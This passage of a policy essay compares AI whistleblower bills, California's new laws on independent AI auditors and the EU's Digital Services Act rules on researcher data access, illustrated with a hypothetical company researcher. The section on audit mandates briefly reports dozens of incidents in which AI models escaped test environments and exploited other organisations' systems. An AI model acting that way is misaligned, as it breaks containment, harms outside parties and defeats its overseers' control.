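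S. 1792 would protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and reports of "AI violations". An AI violation can be a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The National Whistleblower Center considers the part about danger particularly significant, because traditional protections often apply only to conduct that is already illegal. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the law that protects federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not taken it to require a catastrophe.

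Mara's finding about medicines might well qualify. But the bill does not clearly protect a report of danger alone, because the danger becomes a violation only when someone fails to respond to it properly. An employee who writes to a senator about a fault before her managers know of it may have no violation to report. The same wording applies to reports inside the company, so even her first warning to her managers might be unprotected. A judge could read the bill more broadly, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding a few words.

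S. 1792 has much broader coverage than SB 53. It would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, and is not limited to companies that train the largest models. These workers could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member or committee of Congress, or someone with authority inside the company. The list again omits the press and the public, and it also omits outside evaluators.

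An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the US labor secretary. If she had no final decision after 180 days, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, double her lost pay, damages and legal costs. Her employer could not use a contract to make her waive these rights or go to arbitration first.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, wants to add two protections that SB 53 already has in some form. One is an early court order for an employee with a reasonable claim of retaliation, who could otherwise go 180 days without a salary. The other, based on a rule of the US financial markets regulator, is a ban on using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports.

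In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as a bill it must pass. In August Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote. S. 1792 already covered contractors when Grassley introduced it, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added them.

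The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in 2026, has a narrower threshold. It would protect employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law or regulations on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). It would not protect those who report a danger that breaks no law, which was the problem the Right to Warn signatories had raised. Obernolte has backed both thresholds, since he also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, according to wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

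| | SB 53 (California) | S. 1792 and the defence-bill amendment | Great American AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone may report | A catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53 | A security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A breach of federal law on AI |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors |
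| Who may receive the report | The attorney general, federal authorities, people with authority in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, people with authority in the company | The sponsor's summary names no recipients |
| Main remedies | Early court order, company must prove its reasons, legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal costs |
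| Status | Law | S. 1792 in a Senate committee in June 2026; amendment proposed the same month | Discussion draft |

The draft could also weaken SB 53. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* states that the draft would, for three years, override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. SB 53's employee protections apply only to companies that develop such models, so a court might have to decide whether the draft overrides them. If it did, a safety researcher in California who feared a catastrophe but could not point to a broken law would lose protection she has now. The state's older whistleblower law would probably still apply, because the draft does not override general laws.

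On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which they developed from the draft. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), the announcement of the bill, lists audits, incident reports and a single national standard on catastrophic risk, but does not mention whistleblowers. In September the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

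Grassley's bill has been received more warmly than the Great American AI Act. Its backers include the National Employment Law Project, the Secure AI Project and The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers. The Office of Sen. Coons (2025) also published an endorsement from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group. The Great American AI Act drew opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). But that draft also covers subjects from cybersecurity to education, so opposition to it is weak evidence of what people think of its whistleblower clause. Despite the support for Grassley's bill, S. 1792, it was still in committee a year after he introduced it.

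### Trade secrets in a report to government

A whistleblower may also be sued for revealing trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 reduces this risk (18 U.S.C. 1833(b)). It gives her immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She can also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. If she sues her employer for retaliation, she can give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case under similar conditions.

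Employers must mention this immunity in any contract with an employee or contractor that covers confidential information. A company that leaves it out can still sue under the Act, but it cannot collect punitive damages or legal fees from that person.

Suppose a researcher believes that her company lied to a federal agency about how it trained a model. She can give the agency the confidential training records that support her suspicion, but she cannot expect immunity if she posts them online or sends them to a journalist. The immunity also does not cover a direct report to an evaluator such as METR, because METR is not a government official.

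The immunity also may not extend to every danger that an employee could report under S. 1792. S. 1792 protects a "lawful act" of providing information. If an employee gives a senator trade secrets about a danger that breaks no law, her employer could argue that the 2016 immunity does not apply and that her disclosure was therefore unlawful. A court might reject that argument, but she would have to risk her savings to find out. Congress could close the gap by extending the immunity to every report that S. 1792 protects.

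The immunity applies to liability under trade secret law and does not explicitly cover breach of contract, so a company may still try to sue over a confidentiality agreement. It also does not stop a company from firing a whistleblower, and it does not excuse breaking into a system to get the documents.

### The case for a right to publish

SB 53 and S. 1792 contain no right to publish, and the official summary of the Great American AI Act lists none. Among the changes that campaigners want in S. 1792, AIWI's proposal on public disclosure comes closest to such a right. It would protect someone who goes public after reports inside or outside the company have failed, when such reports would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. This would help Mara if her managers and a regulator had ignored her finding about medicines, but not with the homework tutor, where there is no danger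 to report.

Germany gives university staff a narrow right to publish. Under its law on employee inventions, academics may disclose an invention they made at work as part of their teaching or research, usually after giving the university two months' notice. The university can use that time to apply for a patent, but cannot keep the invention secret permanently. The German rule shows that a legislature can write a right to publish with a fixed notice period. It doesn't show that companies could operate under one, because a university has much less to lose from an unwelcome finding than a company that sells the product under study.

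The best argument for extending the idea to AI companies is that most useful findings about a product are not accusations. Mara may not know whether the tutor caused the lower exam scores or whether weaker pupils were more eager to use it. A whistleblower has to decide that something is wrong before she speaks, but a researcher can publish an uncertain result and let other researchers test it. A regulator with two education specialists could not test it as well as they could.

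A right to publish could also benefit the employer. If head teachers know that the company cannot stop its researchers from publishing bad results, they have more reason to believe the good ones. The right would cover every researcher, including those who could not win it by threatening to leave. Because it would let employees speak without forcing the company to, it might avoid some of the constitutional objections to compelled disclosure that xAI has raised in California.

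A dispute over one passage could delay a whole paper until after the product launches. In the medicine example, the new chatbot goes on sale in 35 days. If the company had 30 days to review Mara's paper, she could publish five days before the launch. But if the company then disputed one passage and an arbitrator took another two weeks, the paper would come out nine days after the launch. A law could avoid this by letting her publish the undisputed parts on day 30, so that a dispute over the training recipe would not delay the 11% figure.

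### Objections to a right to publish

A legislator would first have to define research. AI companies measure their products all the time, and few people think an analyst should be free to publish every weekly sales chart. But if the law covered only what a company calls research, the company could call Mara's next study a product review. A better definition would cover any written study of how a product affects its users or the public, provided it has a method and a result. This would include the tutor study whatever the company called it, but not a study that managers cancelled a week before Mara finished it.

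Another objection is that the company paid for the work. In the United States, an employer normally owns the copyright in what employees write as part of their jobs. The company may also have supplied expensive computing power and ordered the study only to improve its tutor. Copyright protects the wording of a paper but not the facts in it, so a law could let Mara report her results without giving her rights to the company's text. The objection about payment is harder to answer. Whistleblower law already overrides an employer's interests when people are in danger, but the case for doing so is weaker when the harm is a few lost exam points. A legislature could reasonably limit the right to publish to results and exclude the company's methods and software.

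Mara's evidence is hard to publish because it consists of private conversations. People who ask a chatbot about their antidepressants have not agreed to appear in a journal, and removing their names may not be enough if they mentioned a rare illness and a small town. Mara could publish totals, such as the 11% rate, and keep the conversations on the company's machines. But then other scientists could not check how she coded them, and the company might tell the press that she had misread them while refusing to show the evidence. An independent expert with access to the logs could settle that dispute and judge whether a privacy objection was genuine. Without that check, a company could use its customers' privacy to block almost any paper.

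The most serious objection is that companies would employ fewer people like Mara. Suppose a company carries out ten studies of possible harms a year and publishes four. After the law passes, it carries out only seven and publishes them all. The public sees three more studies than before, but the company does three fewer and may miss faults it could have fixed. If it cut back to three studies, the public would also see one fewer than before. Nobody knows which outcome is more likely.

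Whether a company would keep funding research under a right to publish probably depends on the subject. A company needs to know whether its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, because injured customers may sue and hospitals may stop buying. It has much less commercial need to know how many jobs its products destroy. A right to publish would therefore be least reliable for research like that of OpenAI's economists, which a company could stop funding without making its product worse.

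## California's laws on independent AI auditors

Outside auditors could still look for harms if an AI company stopped paying its own staff to do so, provided the company was required to give them access. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws about such auditors, though neither requires AI companies to hire them. SB 813 creates an official designation for private assessors of AI systems, known as independent verification organisations. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their work.

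Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires an AI company to accept an auditor. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that the law does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to engage a verification organisation or undergo an audit. AB 1405 puts duties on auditors and none on developers. Some news reports gave the opposite impression. CBS News ran the headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions California's "new audit requirements".

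### An official designation for assessors

Under SB 813, California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations apply for the designation, what they have to show and how they can lose it. The law sets no date for the first designation.

The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it assesses. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

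SB 813 offers some protection against evaluators who are careless with secrets. The agency must consider cybersecurity lapses, conflicts of interest and misleading audit reports when it writes its procedures for suspending or removing an organisation.

Each designated organisation must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes to its funding and governance. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but any published version must describe the type of material removed and the reason, as far as security allows. The law does not require the organisation to report what it found at any particular company, so the reports might not include this.

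### A register of auditors

AB 1405 starts later. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that day only those on it may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit". A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. For example, SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published plans for managing catastrophic risks, so checking whether a company follows its plans would probably count as a covered audit. A study of whether Mara's homework tutor lowers exam scores probably would not, because no state law forbids selling a tutor that lowers scores.

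An earlier version of AB 1405 applied only to audits required by state statute, according to a California Assembly analysis. The final definition also covers audits that a company orders voluntarily. This broader scope matters because California does not yet require AI developers to undergo safety audits.

Registered auditors have to follow several rules on independence:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee does not count as such a tie.
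- It may not audit a system or control that it materially helped to design, build or run.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while taking part in its audit.
- Nobody may work on an audit of matters for which they had material responsibility as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months.

The rule against auditing one's own work could affect consulting firms. If Accenture designed a safety control for Anthropic, it could not later audit that control. An earlier version of the rule on jobs barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, but under the final law they could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors cover cooling-off periods, so a voluntary safeguard may be stricter than the law on this point.

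The auditor must give the company a report that covers the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence and, where appropriate, suggests remedies for any deficiencies. The report must also disclose material gaps in the auditor's access. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. Legislators removed an earlier version's restrictions on disclosing confidential information, so contracts largely determine what an auditor can disclose. AB 1405 does not give auditors a right to publish, but an auditor could negotiate one, as METR did at Anthropic.

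| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| What the state does | Designates organisations with proven expertise | Registers auditors and publishes their details |
| Deadline | Rules and criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029 |
| Must an assessor take part? | No, the designation is optional | Yes, to offer covered audits from 2029 |
| Who receives the findings about a company? | The law does not specify | The company |
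| Penalty for an assessor | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Must a developer hire an assessor? | No | No |

Registration is much easier to obtain than designation. An auditor must supply details such as its certifications, the standards it applies and a description of its services, but the state does not test its competence before registering it. Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following those of their own profession. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement, but companies that advertise a "California-registered auditor" will probably not mention this.

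### Private experts on the state's terms

The two laws combine outside review with regulation. Private experts examine the AI systems, while the state decides who can be an auditor and can disqualify those who break the rules. This lets a government that has trouble hiring AI specialists rely on specialists employed elsewhere. Auditors can also change a test in weeks, while a legislature may take a year to amend a statute.

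GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), on how California should carry out SB 53, says that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but that the public may come to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and gives government bodies the means to check their claims. Private auditors could do some of that checking, but in California they still need the company's consent to begin.

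The first version of SB 813 gave companies a reason to consent. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), private bodies approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models as safe. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. This protection may have been too generous, since a lenient certifier could have helped a careless developer avoid liability.

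Legislators dropped the presumption. A version from January 2026 would have created a state AI safety commission, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), and the definitions in a California Assembly analysis of another version included audits against an "advanced safety standard". Neither the commission nor that standard is in the law. The only remaining part of the original incentive is a clause that lets a court treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, but not conclusive, evidence. A company worried about lawsuits might still want an audit for that reason. It might equally decide against one because the auditor has to keep a written list of the company's deficiencies for ten years, and a claimant's lawyer could find it.

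### A more demanding design

Miles Brundage, the policy adviser who left OpenAI partly over its limits on publishing, has proposed stricter audits with his co-authors in *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026. The paper defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep and secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, because a model that passes its tests can still be dangerous if the company guards it badly.

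The paper grades audits on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The scale is supposed to let outsiders compare audits.

California's laws have no such scale. Suppose one auditor spends a week reading documents that a company selected, and another spends a year with access to the company's training records. Both could be on the register and sign the statement that AB 1405 requires. Their reports would have to describe the limits of each audit, but a customer who sees only a press release could not tell the two audits apart.

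The proposal also covers more kinds of harm than California's covered audits are likely to, including social harms that develop as people use AI, such as dependence on chatbots or encouragement of self-harm. SB 53 concerns catastrophes, so an auditor checking compliance with it would have no reason to ask for Mara's logs on prescribed medicines, but an auditor working under the proposal would.

The broad scope is a drawback because auditors have better-developed tests for some risks than for others, and there is no accepted limit on how agreeable a chatbot may be. If a legislature required the whole design at once, auditors would have to certify things they cannot yet measure reliably. The legislature could start with claims that auditors can check against records, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, and add other subjects as methods improve.

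### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

SB 813 allows a designated organisation to accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but not on terms that make the payment or its amount depend on the results. This prevents a company from offering a bonus for a clean report, but the company can still hire a different assessor the next year.

Suppose an audit firm has five clients that each pay it $2 million a year, and it tells one of them that its monitoring software is inadequate. The client pays the full fee but gives the next contract to a firm known to be more lenient. The strict firm has lost a fifth of its income, though nobody has broken the rule. Its partners now have a reason to write more lenient reports on the other four clients.

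Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, which creates the same problem for investors. But a listed company has to hire some auditor, so a strict firm loses clients only to other auditors. Where audits are voluntary, as they are under California's two laws, a strict firm can also lose clients that decide not to be audited. A mandate would therefore ease the payment problem a little, even if companies kept choosing their auditors.

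Brundage and his co-authors suggest disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods and standard contract terms that stop a company from steering an audit away from its weak points. They also suggest exploring ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the company. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit evaluators and provide funding, because companies now select their own outside assessors.

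An industry body could also pool the money. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. Brokers fund that authority through fees but cannot replace an examiner they dislike. This works because the law obliges most of them to join. If AI companies could leave the new body whenever they liked, its testers would have the same worry as the strict audit firm.

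### Who wanted the laws

The Assembly voted 67 to 6 for SB 813, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and the Senate approved the final version with no votes against. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, was the bill's official source. The philanthropic group Omidyar Network (2026) supported both bills in a June letter, calling them "a thoughtful and durable framework".

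OpenAI announced its support for both laws on the day Newsom signed them, and urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what a model can do, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI gave up little by supporting the state laws, since they don't require it to hire anyone. Its call for national requirements is more significant, because those would bind both OpenAI and its competitors. They could also replace differing state rules, an outcome OpenAI has asked for. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability, and for stronger public institutions that can test models before release and support independent assessments.

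The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills. It argued that California was setting its own rules for AI auditing while national and international standards were still developing. It said this could add to regulatory fragmentation, in which a company has to follow several sets of rules whose differences don't make anyone safer.

Companies must duplicate work when states require different audit formats. Suppose four states each require an annual audit that takes 400 hours of a company's staff time. If every state insists on its own format, the audits take 1,600 hours. If the states accept one common report, with 50 hours of extra work for each state, they take 600, and engineers can use the time saved to fix faults. SB 813 partly addresses this problem. The agency must align its criteria with existing professional standards where practicable, and let organisations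 reuse assessments prepared for similar requirements. How much time this saves will depend on whether other states do the same.

The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an earlier draft of AB 1405 for a different reason. According to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing, the Chamber's representative called the bill "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging an auditor's quality, and said a register without them would create distrust. The final law only partly addresses this objection. Legislators moved the starting date from 2027 to 2029, which gives the profession time to develop standards. But the register will open even if there are none by then, because auditors have to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

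### The November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which directed agencies to speed up work on the two laws and called for expert advice on updating the state's AI safety rules. The resulting report came out on 18 November. Its advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a professor who studies how law can govern AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office.

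The report recommends that California set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing and verification while they train, develop and deploy their models, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. Some journalists mistakenly thought California had already enacted these measures.

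These proposals would become binding only if the legislature passed a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the September laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

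SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He said that it applied strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. A July 2025 draft of SB 53 also required annual audits. These would have begun in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to a California Assembly analysis, but legislators removed the requirement before the bill became law. Becerra would have a stronger case for requiring audits, because there have since been dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in other organisations' systems.

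Illinois went further than California in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires annual independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop. A large company that turns auditors away in California may therefore have to admit one to comply with Illinois law.

### Could Congress cancel state audits?

In September the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on the talks. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. The negotiators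 disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and they had not published any text by mid-September.

Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, the House bill on audits and a single national standard. When Newsom released the November recommendations, he still complained that Washington had created no meaningful oversight of AI. He asked Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum.

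Laws can be revoked too, and under these bills Congress could cancel Illinois's audits or California's register. But the Senate negotiators would replace the state laws with a federal duty, whereas a company that drops a voluntary safeguard doesn't have to replace it.

The timing could still leave a period without mandatory audits. Suppose Congress overrides state laws from July 2027, but the federal agency needs until January 2029 to write its audit rules. For 18 months, companies would have no legal duty to undergo an audit, and the public would depend on their promises. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state law in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

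The argument about repeal overlooks that a mandate can be removed before it takes effect. In California, the governor or the legislature removed the duty to undergo audits each time before it took effect, so there was nothing to repeal. The laws that did pass are also vulnerable, because a mandate becomes harder to revoke once people rely on it, and a distant starting date delays that. AB 1405's register of auditors opens in 2029, so if Congress overrode the law in 2027, no auditor would have registered and few people would notice the loss. An override might not apply to AB 1405, which regulates auditors, if the federal statute cancelled only state laws on the development of AI models.

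Voluntary commitments have been much faster. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies in the White House accord have each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. That is a year before California's deadline for deciding who qualifies as a verification organisation. But each company will choose its own auditor without California's criteria, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

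### What an audit can do for a company's own researchers

An audit can spare an employee from having to be a whistleblower. Suppose one of Mara's colleagues tests whether models can help someone build a biological weapon, and managers skip a test that the company's published plan requires. Without an auditor, the colleague has to decide whether to risk her job by reporting it. An auditor who compares the plan with the test records would probably notice the missing test without her help. Managers who expect an audit also have a reason to listen when she first objects.

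Researchers who talk to an auditor get little protection from AB 1405. The law bars auditors from punishing their own staff for reporting the auditor's violations to the authorities, but it places no such limit on the company being audited. If Mara noticed that an auditor had ignored half the logs, she could report the auditor through the state's website. Her employer might work out who had complained, and she would need another law to protect her if it retaliated. SB 53's employee protections would probably not help, because they do not cover reports to outside auditors and her work does not concern catastrophic risk.

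Neither law gives her the right to publish, and her employer could even use an audit against her. If she told a journalist that the chatbot encourages people to stop taking their medicines, the company could reply that a registered auditor found no deficiencies. The reply could be true even if she were right, because the auditor would have checked only the company's controls against catastrophes. The audit report would have to describe that limited scope, but the journalist would not have the report.

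## Europe's legal right of access to platform data

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give outside researchers data for certain kinds of study. This goes further than California, where auditors need a company's consent before they can start work.

Researchers wanted a legal right because companies kept withdrawing access they had allowed. X (then Twitter) ended free academic access to its data feed in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that platforms have also been restricting access partly to stop rival AI developers from training on their data.

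### Public and non-public data

*Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, explains that Article 40 treats public and non-public data differently. Researchers apply directly to the company for data that anyone can see, such as public posts. For data that only the company can see, they apply to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator, which can approve them as "vetted researchers" for a particular project. The right to public data has applied since 2023, but the right to non-public data took full effect only in late October 2025.

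The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the procedure for requesting non-public data under Article 40. Its examples of what researchers may request include individual users' networks of connections and logs of changes to content moderation systems, which the academics in Meta's 2020 election study lacked. Researchers cannot make a company run an experiment for them, but they can also ask for the results of tests it ran on new features before releasing them.

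Companies must also publish catalogues of the data they hold, which could help outsiders who don't know what to ask for. The catalogues don't have to be complete, and researchers may request data that is missing from them.

### An application about TikTok

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes one of the first applications, submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the EU opened its portal. Their team of two computer scientists and a legal scholar, from two Dutch universities, wanted to study whether paid influencers and political live streams had unfairly boosted candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They asked for public posts that were hard to collect and for records that only TikTok had, including content users had reported and the internal guidelines for enforcing its community standards.

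Under the delegated act, each applicant must belong to a research organisation and declare independence from commercial interests relevant to the project. The application must disclose who funds the project and explain why the researchers need the data and how they will keep it secure. Each applicant must also commit to publishing the results free of charge, whereas Facebook's 2020 terms merely allowed academics to publish.

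The team applied through the Dutch coordinator, but the Dutch assessment was only advisory. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, had the final decision because TikTok has its EU base there. Coimisiún na Meán was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then covered, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

On 19 February 2026 the Irish regulator refused the application, which had failed on five of seven points. One failure was almost trivial, since the applicants had full-time university jobs but submitted the proof in a language that the Irish authority does not officially use. On the other four, more substantial points, the regulator wanted more detail about their independence from commercial interests, their security arrangements, their reasons for requesting the data and time periods, and what they could publish without exposing personal information.

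Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this. They had treated the application like a bid for a research grant, when it was a legal request that someone could challenge in court. They now advise involving the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. Small universities may not have all these staff. The Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009), a consolidated version of the statute, gives refused applicants 14 days to ask the Irish regulator for a review. Researchers who already have access have the same right if the regulator proposes to end it early.

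### When the platform objects

If the application had succeeded, the Irish regulator would have sent TikTok a "reasoned request" specifying the data, the dates of access and the conditions. TikTok could have asked for changes only on the grounds that it did not have the data, or that access would create significant vulnerabilities in its security or in the protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It would also have had to propose another way to provide the data, or other data that served the same purpose, according to the text of the law in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*.

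The regulator decides whether the objection is justified. It considers how likely and serious the harm would be, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations do not automatically justify a refusal. They can only justify changing how the researchers get access, for instance by adding stricter security.

If TikTok objected to sharing its enforcement guidelines because spammers could use a leaked copy to evade them, the regulator could have the researchers read them in a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system that logs what each person opens and limits copying. TikTok or a third party could run it. The regulator could also require a non-disclosure agreement. These measures would let the researchers use the guidelines while protecting them from spammers and competitors. A vetted researcher needs the regulator's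 agreement to see such confidential material, whereas Liam Byrne needed Anthropic's agreement when he asked to see METR's unredacted report in confidence.

The regulator can also test a company's claim that the data does not exist. In the 2020 study, the academics had to take Meta's word about what was feasible, but under the EU rules the company must give evidence, for example by showing that encryption prevents it from reading the data. The regulator can consult independent experts, and Article 40 separately requires companies to explain to the regulator how their algorithms work.

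A company that loses can request mediation at its own expense. The regulator doesn't have to take part, and its decision stands if the two sides cannot agree. The company may also go to court.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide on the application | Coordinator in the platform's country | 80 working days, or longer if it gives reasons |
| Ask for changes to the request | Platform | 15 days |
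| Decide on the changes | Coordinator | 15 days |
| Ask for mediation | Platform | 5 working days |
| Choose a mediator and begin | Coordinator and platform | 20 working days |
| Complete the mediation | Mediator and the parties | Up to 40 working days |

If everyone used all the time allowed, these steps would take about 33 weeks, and a court case could add much more. That may be tolerable for a study of a past election, but it is far too long for a study of a chatbot that goes on sale in five weeks.

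The delegated act gives the company no power to approve the resulting paper. But a non-disclosure agreement could restrict what the researchers publish, and other scientists might be unable to check their work. Goanta and Iamnitchi suspect that some of the most sensitive data will not suit ordinary journal publication, and suggest that universities may need new forms of peer review for it.

### Ten months without an approval

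Coordinators across the EU had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for social media data, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said in a conference talk in mid-September that the coordinators had not yet approved any applications, according to Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026).

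The objection procedure is largely untested. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a 2026 briefing by the law firm Matheson, noted that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any platform a request. Nobody knows how often companies will invoke trade secrets, or how sceptical the regulator will be of those claims.

Part of the delay is probably temporary. Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before the Irish regulator had published its guidance, and later applicants can learn from their mistakes. But some obstacles are part of the design. Weller said that coordinators go through several rounds of questions with researchers before considering approval, and that anyone comparing platforms must apply separately for each one. She also called the companies' data catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. CELE's *Data Access for Researchers*, a commentary from an Argentine centre that studies free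 expression, criticises the rules for giving regulators wide discretion. It also warns that a request may fail because the data is available elsewhere, although the delegated act lets researchers argue that the other source is unreliable.

Strict vetting makes sense because some of this data records what individual people read, watched and wrote. While the EU was drafting the rules, companies argued that researchers would handle such data carelessly. Weller pointed out that the same companies regularly sell data.

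Comparing the legal right with company permission is awkward for supporters of mandates. Meta's consent in 2020 gave 17 academics results from inside Facebook that they could publish. By mid-September 2026, the legal right to non-public data had not given anyone access. The right may do better once regulators approve some applications, and it doesn't depend on a company's consent, which Meta declined to offer again in 2024. But a researcher choosing a project for the next two years has good reason to hesitate before relying on it.

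### Enforcement against X, Meta and TikTok

The Commission has enforced the right to public data more vigorously. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaking the DSA, including €40 million for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) examines the decision in detail. For five months after the duty took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time.

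X also rejected researchers who lived outside the EU or whose work didn't fit its very narrow interpretation of systemic risk. The data it offered was equivalent to a package that anyone could buy for $5,000 a month, so the dispute was not about trade secrets. The Commission decided that researchers studying public data need not be in the EU or belong to an institution, and that X may not forbid eligible researchers to collect the data themselves with software. It gave X until mid-April 2026 to draw up a plan for fixing these problems.

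Enforcement was slow. The Commission issued its preliminary findings in July 2024 and its decision 17 months later. A doctoral student whose data request X rejected in late 2023 would have waited about two years for that decision, and the decision alone would not have given her any data.

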